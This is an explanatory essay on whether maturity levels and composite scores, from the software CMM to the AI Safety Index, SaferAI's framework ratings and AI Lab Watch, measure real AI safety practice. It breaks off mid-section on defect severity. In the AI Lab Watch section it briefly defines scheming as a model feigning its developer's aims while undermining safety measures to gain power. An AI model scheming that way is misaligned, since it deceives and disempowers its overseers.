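# Do maturity models and composite scores for AI safety practice measure anything real?

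## What would it mean for a safety score to measure something real?

Maturity models and composite scores are two ways to grade how an organisation works. A maturity model assigns the organisation, or one of its processes, to one of several ordered levels according to which practices it has in place. A composite score combines many separate ratings into a single number or letter. Software buyers have used maturity levels since the 1980s, and economists and governments have long used composite scores to compare countries. More recently, nonprofit groups have graded AI developers on their safety practice, meaning what a company does to find, reduce and govern the risks of its systems, rather than what it says it does.

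The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one such grade. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to assess nine companies. In July 2026 it gave a C+ to Anthropic, which develops Claude, and an F to xAI, which develops Grok. These grades correspond to scores of 2.66 and 0.65 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

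Those two grades show that a panel of experts, on average, rated one company above the other. Any further conclusion is an inference. Anthropic may have published more about its precautions than xAI has, or it may take more precautions. Its models may be less likely to contribute to a disaster, or they may have hurt fewer people so far. These are four different claims, and the first could be true while the rest were false. The index aims to help the public and policymakers "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments", so it is meant to support more than a claim about publishing. Yet the Future of Life Institute also found, in the same exercise, that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from what their companies do, which makes stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice.

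### The ladder and the weighted sum

The maturity ladder began as an answer to a purchasing problem. The US Department of Defense depended more and more on software, and its services needed a way to judge which contractors could competently produce it, as El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, recount. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the department sponsors at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on a framework in November 1986. Watts Humphrey, drawing on earlier experience at IBM, described five stages through which software organisations improve, and a questionnaire then turned the stages into a number that a procurement officer could use. The framework grew into the Capability Maturity Model, or CMM. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1*, describe its five levels roughly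 as follows:

1. Initial: staff improvise, plans collapse in a crisis, and success depends on the heroics of particular people.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and requirements on each project, so that the organisation can repeat an earlier success.
3. Defined: the whole organisation has a documented standard process, which each project adapts to its own needs.
4. Managed: the organisation sets numerical quality goals and measures its processes and products against them.
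5. Optimizing: staff trace defects to their causes and keep changing the process to prevent them.

Assessors decide the level in an appraisal, which draws on interviews and documents. The CMM is a staged model, so the whole organisation gets one level. To reach a level, it must have every practice assigned to that level and the levels below in place. Configuration management, which tracks versions of a program and its documents, belongs to Level 2, and peer review belongs to Level 3. A contractor with excellent peer reviews but no configuration management is therefore at Level 1.

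A continuous model rates each process separately and produces a profile. The international standard ISO/IEC 15504 does this on a scale from 0 to 5. The same contractor would get a high mark for one process and a low mark for another, and the buyer would have to decide which mattered. CMMI, the CMM's successor, allows both forms. The staged form rests on a stronger claim about the world, because it fixes the order in which an organisation should acquire its practices.

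Even a correct level gives only a ranking. Paulk and colleagues describe the levels as an ordinal scale, so Level 4 is higher than Level 2 but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5.

A composite score is built from indicators, each of which is one rated item, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. The usual recipe first puts the indicators on a common scale, often by subtracting the lowest value in the group and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest, so that each runs from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

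score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the rescaled indicators and the w's are weights that sum to 1. Unlike the staged ladder, this aggregation rule allows compensation, meaning that a high mark on one indicator offsets a low mark on another. If external testing and whistleblower protection count equally, a company with 0.2 for testing and 1.0 for whistleblower protection scores 0.6, the same as a company with 0.6 for both. A rule that took the lowest value would give the two companies 0.2 and 0.6. Averages in real safety grades cover similar spreads. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", the part of the index that deals with keeping control of very advanced systems.

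### What a measurement has to pass

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes such as ability, has worked out what to ask of any instrument of this sort, and El Emam and Goldenson applied its methods to software appraisals. The most basic demand is reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent assessments give the same result. Classical test theory writes a rating as

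X = T + E

where X is the rating an organisation received, T is the average it would receive over many repeated assessments, and E is the error on this occasion. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, in other words the share of the differences between organisations' ratings that is not noise. For a contractor the error term can cost money. If two firms differ by one level and the difference is an accident of who sat on the assessment team, the loser has lost the contract by chance.

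A safety score must be reliable to be useful, but a reliable score may still not measure safety. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of measuring children's intelligence by how far they can throw a stone. A child who throws far on Monday will throw far on Tuesday, so the measure is highly repeatable, but it has almost nothing to do with intelligence. A safety score could fail in the same way. Assessors might agree perfectly about how thoroughly each company documents its policies, but their agreement would show only that thorough documentation is easy to recognize.

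Validity means that the procedure measures what people take it to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, nobody can certify a safety index as valid in general. A C+ might summarise a company's openness well but predict its accidents poorly, so each interpretation needs its own evidence.

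A score has content validity if its indicators sample all parts of what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper about testing AI agents, warns that an evaluation may cover only "an easily measurable subset". For AI developers, that subset includes published policies, because anyone can check whether a company has them. It is much harder for an outsider to find out whether a product manager overruled the safety team.

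Construct validity is the broader question of whether a score reflects the thing it is named after, the "construct". A score can fail by leaving out part of the construct or by including something foreign to it. The Future of Life Institute says that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and that their ratings in the safety index largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. Whether that is an error depends on what the index is supposed to measure. The effect of national law would contaminate a measure of a company's own initiative, but a measure of how safely the company operates should count a rule it obeys as much as a rule it invented.

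Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later outcomes, such as defects or incidents. Much of the case for the CMM depended on it. Paulk and colleagues wrote that an organisation's maturity helps predict whether a project will meet its goals. As maturity rose, they expected results to come closer to targets and vary less around them, and the targets themselves to improve. Researchers can check these claims against budgets, schedules and bug counts.

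### Thermometers and shopping baskets

Saying that a score "reflects" something assumes that the thing exists. A room has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, the temperature makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, and if two thermometers on the same wall disagree, at least one is wrong. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, explain that this kind of measure is reflective, meaning that an underlying trait causes the values of its indicators. In a formative measure, the indicators instead determine the thing measured. The paper's standard example is socioeconomic status, which is made up of education, occupation, income and neighbourhood. A person who finishes college rises in status even if their job, pay and address stay the same, because education is part of what status means.

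A cost-of-living index is also a formative measure. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, weight each by how much people spend on it, and track the total price. If they drop rent from the basket, the index measures something else, whereas a reading test with three questions removed still tests reading. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) says that changing the indicators or weights of any composite changes its meaning as well as its value.

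A basket therefore cannot be true in the way a thermometer reading can, because there is no further quantity for it to match. A pensioner's basket and a student's will show different rates of inflation without either being wrong. The index can still be useful to people who buy roughly what is in it, but it can mislead people who spend half their income on something it leaves out. A rule for the arithmetic does not help with this because, as Kruasom points out, the rule defines the number, and someone still has to justify what the number is called.

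Software assessors mostly treated maturity as a single underlying trait. In the statistical model that El Emam and Goldenson set out, this hidden trait causes an organisation to follow written policies for managing requirements and for planning projects. If so, answers about these practices should rise and fall together, and items that don't are suspect. Safety composites look more like collections of components their makers chose, such as governance, whistleblowing and testing, and these need not rise and fall together. But headline writers who call one company "safer" than another are treating the composite as a measure of a single underlying trait.

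The difference matters when, for example, a company appoints a chief risk officer because an index gives marks for having one. On the basket view, the company's safety practice has improved, because the post is part of that practice. On the thermometer view, the post is only a sign of a careful organisation, so the company has raised its score without becoming more careful.

### From document to harm

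Most people who consult a safety score ultimately care about harm, but assessors can usually see only evidence that is far removed from it. A score based on a company's documents supports a claim about harm only if the documents reflect what the company does, its practices indicate how much risk its systems pose, and that risk indicates how much harm results.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. These policies set out how a developer will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Scores across 65 weighted criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

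A company's written policy may not match its practice, since the company may ignore the policy or do sensible things it never wrote down. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" even for decisions as serious as pausing development, so almost any conduct would be consistent with them. California's SB-53 gives large developers somewhat more reason to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violations, but it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

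A score for safety practices reflects risk only if those practices work. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Applying them to AI assumes, reasonably, that what reduced risk in those fields will also reduce it here. Even if that assumption is right, a perfect measure of practice would not rank companies by danger, because risk also depends on how capable a model is and how widely people use it. A careful company with the most powerful model could pose more danger than a careless one with a weak model.

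Luck also makes a safety score hard to check against outcomes, because a high risk may produce no harm for years and a low one may produce a disaster in its first month. The CMM's predictions were testable because software engineers could count defects and late deliveries by the hundred. There may be no such count for the worst harms that people fear from AI. Stelling and colleagues observe that irreversible or global harms would remove the feedback from accidents that older industries learned from. Evidence of predictive validity will have to come from smaller incidents, and it is uncertain whether these have the same causes as large ones.

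An index may include a model's result on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, which is itself an indirect measure of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls such results a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because researchers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to scenarios, then the model's responses to a number. Only 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, external regulation or societal standard.

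A score based on documents can be almost useless for predicting recorded harm, even when each link in the chain between them looks respectable. With invented but generous figures, documents might correlate with practice at 0.7, practice with risk at 0.5, and risk with recorded harm at 0.3. If the relations are linear and documents have no other connection with harm, the correlation between documents and recorded harm is the product of the three, about 0.1.

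A weak result would also be hard to diagnose. El Emam and Goldenson noted that every software appraisal rests on two premises, that the listed practices are good ones and that the rating accurately shows how far an organisation follows them. If ratings fail to predict performance, that alone does not show which premise was false. Anyone trying to improve the appraisal needs to know, though it hardly mattered to a buyer who only wanted to pick a contractor, since the practices and the rating came as a package.

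We can ask whether any level or score that an AI developer receives is valid, gameable and useful. It is valid if it tracks safer practice and, ultimately, fewer harms. It is gameable if a company can raise it without improving safety. Whether it is useful depends on who is using it and for what decision. A procurement officer choosing between two bidders needs only a ranking that is right more often than a guess. A regulator deciding whether a model may be released needs to know whether the risk is acceptable, and even the best company in a ranking may still pose an unacceptable risk.

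## Which levels and scores are given to AI developers, and how are they worked out?

Three scorecards rate named AI developers, and enough of their methods is published for an outsider to reproduce at least part of the arithmetic. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel to read a file of evidence on each company and give letter grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit specialising in risk management, scores the text of companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which its author stopped updating in 2025, recorded one person's judgement of what companies were doing about extreme risks. Maturity models for AI also exist, but their designers offer them mainly to help companies improve their own practices.

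### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute first chooses which companies to grade. For the Summer 2026 edition, it started from the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems and required at least one company each from North America, Asia and Europe. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

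The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) deals with tests of a company's current flagship models: evaluations of dangerous capabilities, experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- Current harms (9) takes in results on safety benchmarks, protection against users who retrain a model to strip out its safeguards, watermarking and privacy. The institute added two indicators this year, on serious incidents and on military use.
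- Safety frameworks (4) deals with the published policy, with one indicator each for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks.
- Existential safety (4) looks at plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models inside the company, and safety research.
- Governance and accountability (4) has one indicator for legal structure and three for whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10) ranges from published system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, to lobbying. A company gets credit here for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

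These domains measure different things. The frameworks domain covers what a company has written, while the institute tells reviewers to grade risk assessment on tests actually carried out and current harms on outcomes. The overall grade averages the domain scores.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute then gather evidence, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026 for this edition. Most of it is public: model documentation, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press investigations. In April they also sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered. The institute cannot check most of what companies report about themselves, and it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

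The seven reviewers receive this evidence sorted by indicator, along with notes on the relevant Chinese, European and American rules. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain on a scale of absolute standards. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, so a reviewer can let one incident outweigh four good benchmark results.

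From here on it is arithmetic. The institute turns the letters into grade points (A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F) and averages the reviewers within each domain. It then averages the six domains:

overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C for governance, for instance, its governance score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or 2.43. The domain would then supply a sixth of the overall score, as every domain does, whether it contains four indicators or ten. These were the results in July 2026:

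| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
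| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round each score down to the next letter grade, a rule that fits all nine overall grades. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, gets a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, but the institute's report is inconsistent about the grade, giving a C in the score table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

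Readers can check the last step only roughly, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes the domain results as letters without decimals. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, compared with its published score of 2.66. Every company's average is lower than its published score, as expected if the domain letters are also rounded down. The averages put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, by 0.68 to 0.57, while the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01, so the order of those two companies isn't meaningful.

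The reviewers' comments show why companies got some of these grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for frameworks without having published one, because reviewers gave some credit for dedicated safety teams. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. xAI got an F in the harms domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. So the panel does consider conduct as well as documents when it has evidence, which mostly comes from journalists, courts and whistleblowers.

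A change in grade between editions is harder to interpret. Both xAI and DeepSeek fell from D in December 2025 to F in July 2026. Over the same months, the institute added the two new harm indicators and a new panellist, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Any of these could have changed a score without a change in how the company handles risk.

In a statement for Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. At least one indicator does count against these companies, since they can hardly stop people from retraining a model they have downloaded. Whether this is a bias or a correct judgement depends on whether open release makes AI more dangerous, and Mistral argues that it makes AI safer by opening models to independent scrutiny. Axios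 also noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who carried out SaferAI's ratings, use far less evidence, only the safety framework, and score it in much finer detail. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted research papers and model documentation, but the team dropped these because a paper may describe something a company tried once, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. Counting them also favored large companies, which publish more.

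Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist. One of them asks whether the framework sets a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company is willing to accept, for every type of risk it covers. A company could meet it with a figure for economic damage from cyberattacks and a number of deaths from biological weapons, or by describing a scenario it would not accept. The rater compares the company's text with the checklist and picks one of seven marks:

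| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the matter |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed in comprehensive detail |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). On some criteria where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, such as testing a model itself or paying outsiders to do it, the company gets the higher of the two scores.

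The team gave 780 marks across the twelve companies. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all the marks for consistency. The team weighted each criterion by how much it thought the criterion mattered. A company's score in each dimension is the weighted average of its marks, and its overall score is the plain average of the four dimension scores. Anthropic's overall score is therefore (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which the paper rounds to 34%.

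| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
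| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Readers can reproduce each company's overall score from its four dimension scores, to within rounding. They can also check any of the 780 individual marks, because Stelling and colleagues published the raters' quoted passages and reasons for all of them. The Future of Life Institute's confidential grades can't be checked this way.

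The bottom row shows the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best mark that any of the twelve earned on each criterion. The team combined those marks with the usual weights and got 54%, three times the median of 18%. The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75%, perhaps because companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries. It is only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, where a company would have to state how much risk it accepts and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit.

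Many of the low scores come from omissions. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit. Anthropic got 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, three companies got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was 0%. No company got more than 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues borrowed their criteria from industries with decades of experience and chose them as an ideal. Anthropic's 34% means that its document covers about a third of that ideal, on their weighting, and doesn't measure how safe the company is.

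SaferAI's raters read only a company's framework and can't see what the company has implemented, so a mark of 100% would show that it had described a measure perfectly. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) wrongly reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures "in an exemplary fashion". The mistake is understandable, because SaferAI's own definitions of the higher marks use the word "implementation".

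The table's rows for G42 and Anthropic need careful reading. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have since criticised Anthropic for retreating from its earlier promise to pause development on its own if necessary. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the paper's figures reflect the older documents and are not the current standings.

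### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch had a narrower focus than the institute's index, assessing what companies were doing to avert an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a completely rewritten version that May in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. The new version listed actions a company could take, grouped them into categories, and gave each company a percentage in each category. He weighted criteria and categories by their current importance for safety and by how informative they were. He describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls".

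These are the last scores in five of the categories:

| Category | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | 44% | 29% | 34% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 4% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Doing and supporting safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
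| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 14% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Protecting models from theft | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Here, a model schemes if it pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four developers zero. Overall, DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

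The scores vary more from one category to another than from one company to another within most categories, because Stein-Perlman set standards that were harder to meet in some categories than in others. For security, he expected a company to be preparing to protect its models "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", roughly the best state hackers in the world. A company could score 3% against that standard and still have good ordinary security. For research, he asked for published work on extreme risks and help for outside researchers, and several companies already did a good deal of both.

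Stein-Perlman wrote in the announcement, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and added that he mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that a more cautious format would lose. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, but nobody in the thread answered. A percentage has meaning only in relation to its checklist, so 37% for research and 37% for security would not be equal achievements.

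Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he left open the possibility of returning or handing it over. The Future of Life Institute uses his record of companies' safety research in its AI Safety Index and adds later publications. The institute also takes its four framework indicators, and much of the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, but its own panel does the grading. The three scorecards are therefore not fully independent. If SaferAI's staff overlooked a passage in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers might never have seen it either.

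### A maturity model for AI risk management

None of these scorecards assigns a company a maturity level, as the CMM did. Consultancies and technology companies have produced many models that do, in the literature on "responsible AI". Microsoft's has five stages, called Latent, Emerging, Developing, Realizing and Leading. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) documents its scoring more fully than most, and bases it on a public standard instead of a company's own idea of good practice.

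The standard is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts good practice into four functions: learning about the risks of an organisation's systems (Map), measuring them (Measure), acting to reduce them (Manage), and organising this work across the company through policies and responsibilities (Govern). NIST did not supply a way to grade an organisation's progress, so Dotan and colleagues set out to create one.

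They turned the framework into 60 statements under nine topics. A typical one reads: "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". The evaluator skips any statement that does not yet apply, such as one about monitoring a product still in design, and can save time by scoring the nine topics instead of the 60 statements. For each item the evaluator judges three things as low, medium or high:

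- Coverage is how much of the relevant part of NIST's framework the company deals with. A company that checks for security problems but ignores unfairness covers less than one that checks for both.
- Robustness is how regular, systematic, well staffed, well funded and adaptable the activity is, and whether it involves the main parts of the business.
- Input diversity is how wide a range of people inside and outside the company contribute to it.

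The idea of robustness comes from four "implementation tiers" that NIST uses for privacy and cybersecurity. At the lowest tier, Partial, staff react to problems as they come up. At Risk Informed, they assess risks, but informally and irregularly. At Repeatable, the company has made the activity a policy or a systematic practice. At Adaptive, it keeps revising the activity as threats and products change. The tiers closely resemble the CMM in running from improvisation to continual adjustment, but NIST does not expect every organisation to aim for the highest one.

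The three judgements then become a score from 1 to 5. The rule behind it gives one point for low, two for medium and three for high:

| Points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A company that is high on coverage and robustness but consults almost nobody has 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points and scores 3. A company that is medium on all three has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points and also scores 3. Of the 27 possible combinations of judgements, 22 give a middle score of 2 or 3.

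Evaluators can average the scores within each of NIST's four functions, or within subjects such as privacy and fairness. Averaging by function gives a company four numbers, such as 4.5 for Govern and 1.5 for each of the others. Dotan and colleagues regard that pattern as a warning that the company may be writing policies it doesn't carry out. A single level for the whole company would hide this pattern. In software appraisal terms, this approach is close to a continuous model. Dotan and colleagues deliberately avoid a fixed order of progress, because a large corporation may begin with policies and a start-up with informal practice.

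Dotan and colleagues tried out the questionnaire on start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics specialists, and left scoring a wide range of companies to later work. They expected evaluators to differ widely in what they accept as evidence. They chose to grade processes rather than results, so a company can earn a 5 for evaluating bias even if its models remain biased.

Newer maturity models deal with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. One, the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, has five levels across twelve areas of governance and draws on the same NIST framework. *The CASE Framework* (2026) notes simulation results in which higher levels were associated with fewer incidents, but criticises models of this kind for measuring only whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. According to *AgentStripes* (2026), a survey that proposes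 its own maturity model, the five-level model has been validated only by simulation. Because a simulation relies on its designers' assumptions about how mature governance works, it can't show that those assumptions are true.

### Safety levels for models

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the best-known levels in AI safety, are numbered sets of safeguards that the company applies to a model according to how dangerous the model could be. They are not maturity levels, which rate an organization, as CMM levels did for software contractors.

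In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published safety frameworks and found that nine define capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous without further protection. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next threshold up is the ability to give such help to the weapons programme of a moderately well-resourced state. The developer tests each new model for these abilities, and a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. According to *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online tracker of developers' conduct, Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic announced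 safeguards at the third level, ASL-3.

Other companies use different names for their levels. OpenAI rates capabilities as High or Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies to define risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached.

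A higher level means different things on the two kinds of scale. A contractor rose from CMM Level 2 to Level 3 when appraisers found that its management had improved. A developer moves from ASL-2 to ASL-3 when it builds a model that may need more protection, and the level does not measure how well the company provides that protection. A careless developer with weak models could stay at the lowest level for years. Microsoft uses both kinds of scale. Its five maturity stages describe organisations, while its frontier framework rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical.

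The two kinds overlap where an assessor of a company's practice can check whether it tested its models properly, recognised that one had crossed a threshold, and had the promised safeguards working in time. SaferAI's criteria cover the company's written commitments on these points, and the AI Safety Index includes some findings on whether it did these things. But the developer usually decides which level its model has reached, so an outsider who treats the level as a grade is relying on the company's assessment of itself.

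| Instrument | What it looks at | Who judges | How it combines judgements | What it claims to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Documents, survey answers, benchmarks, reported conduct and incidents | Seven outside experts | Averages reviewers within each domain, then six domains equally | How responsibly a company develops and deploys AI |
| SaferAI ratings (Stelling and colleagues) | The published safety framework only | SaferAI researchers | Weighted average of criteria, then four dimensions equally | How far written commitments match established risk management |
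| AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman) | Public information on actions against extreme risks | Its author | Weighted criteria within weighted categories | What a company is doing to avert catastrophe |
| NIST-based maturity model (Dotan and colleagues) | Risk-management activities, with evidence for each | Any evaluator, inside or outside the company | Three judgements make a score from 1 to 5; scores averaged by function or subject | How far an organisation follows NIST's recommended practices |
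| ASLs and similar tiers (METR) | A model's dangerous capabilities | Usually the developer | Crossing a threshold triggers the safeguards attached to it | What protection a model needs |

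## Did CMM levels predict software quality?

El Emam and Goldenson cite estimates that, by the late 1990s, software organisations had carried out thousands of CMM appraisals and spent billions of dollars trying to raise their maturity levels. Most of the research on whether this worked came later. Higher levels usually went with better results on defects, costs and schedules, but the size of the advantage varied a great deal, and it is hard to say how much of it the CMM's practices caused.

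### Thirty products from one firm

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from a major IT firm and found that those built at higher maturity levels had better quality. Managers disagreed about whether this kind of careful work took more time and people overall, or whether the time saved on repairs made up for it. At this firm, the extra process avoided more repair work than it added, so total effort and development time both fell.

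This conclusion depends on separating two effects of maturity. In what appears to be an early report on the same products, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, set out the equations. In simplified form they are:

ln(quality) = a₀ + a₁ ln(maturity) + other factors

ln(effort) = b₀ + b₁ ln(quality) + b₂ ln(maturity) + other factors

The other factors include the size of the product. Because of the logarithms, each coefficient gives the percentage change in the left-hand variable that goes with a 1% change in the right-hand one. Higher maturity improves quality, so a₁ is positive. Reviews and documentation take time, so b₂ is positive, but better quality reduces rework, so b₁ is negative. The net effect of maturity on effort is b₂ + a₁b₁, and the firm saves work if a₁b₁ is larger in size than b₂.

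In the early report, a 1% rise in quality was associated with 0.61% less development effort and a 0.45% shorter development time. The savings were larger outside the development team, for example in quality assurance and in the time senior managers spent stepping in when errors occurred.

El Emam and Birk (1999) explain in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* that the researchers measured quality narrowly, as the inverse of defect density, the number of defects relative to the size of the software. They counted only defects found in system and acceptance testing, before customers began to rely on the product.

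*Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000) followed a similar set of about 30 products into use. Maturity had a clear direct effect on quality during development. Its direct effect on quality in production was less certain, with a p-value of 0.058 by one estimation method and 0.036 by another. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Neither estimate includes maturity's indirect benefit. Maturity helped products do well in acceptance testing, and products that did well in testing also did better in production.

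### Severe defects

Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, studied how serious defects were, because a simple count gives a misspelt label the same weight as a system crash. They had records of 7,545 defects in an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code, which one organisation developed over twenty years while it rose from Level 1 to Level 5. Outside teams appraised the organisation, and the developer and the customer checked each other's classification of defects.

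A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or made an important function fail, and as minor if it was only inconvenient or cosmetic. Testers found 6,190 of the defects before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 in production. Roughly 60% of each group were severe.

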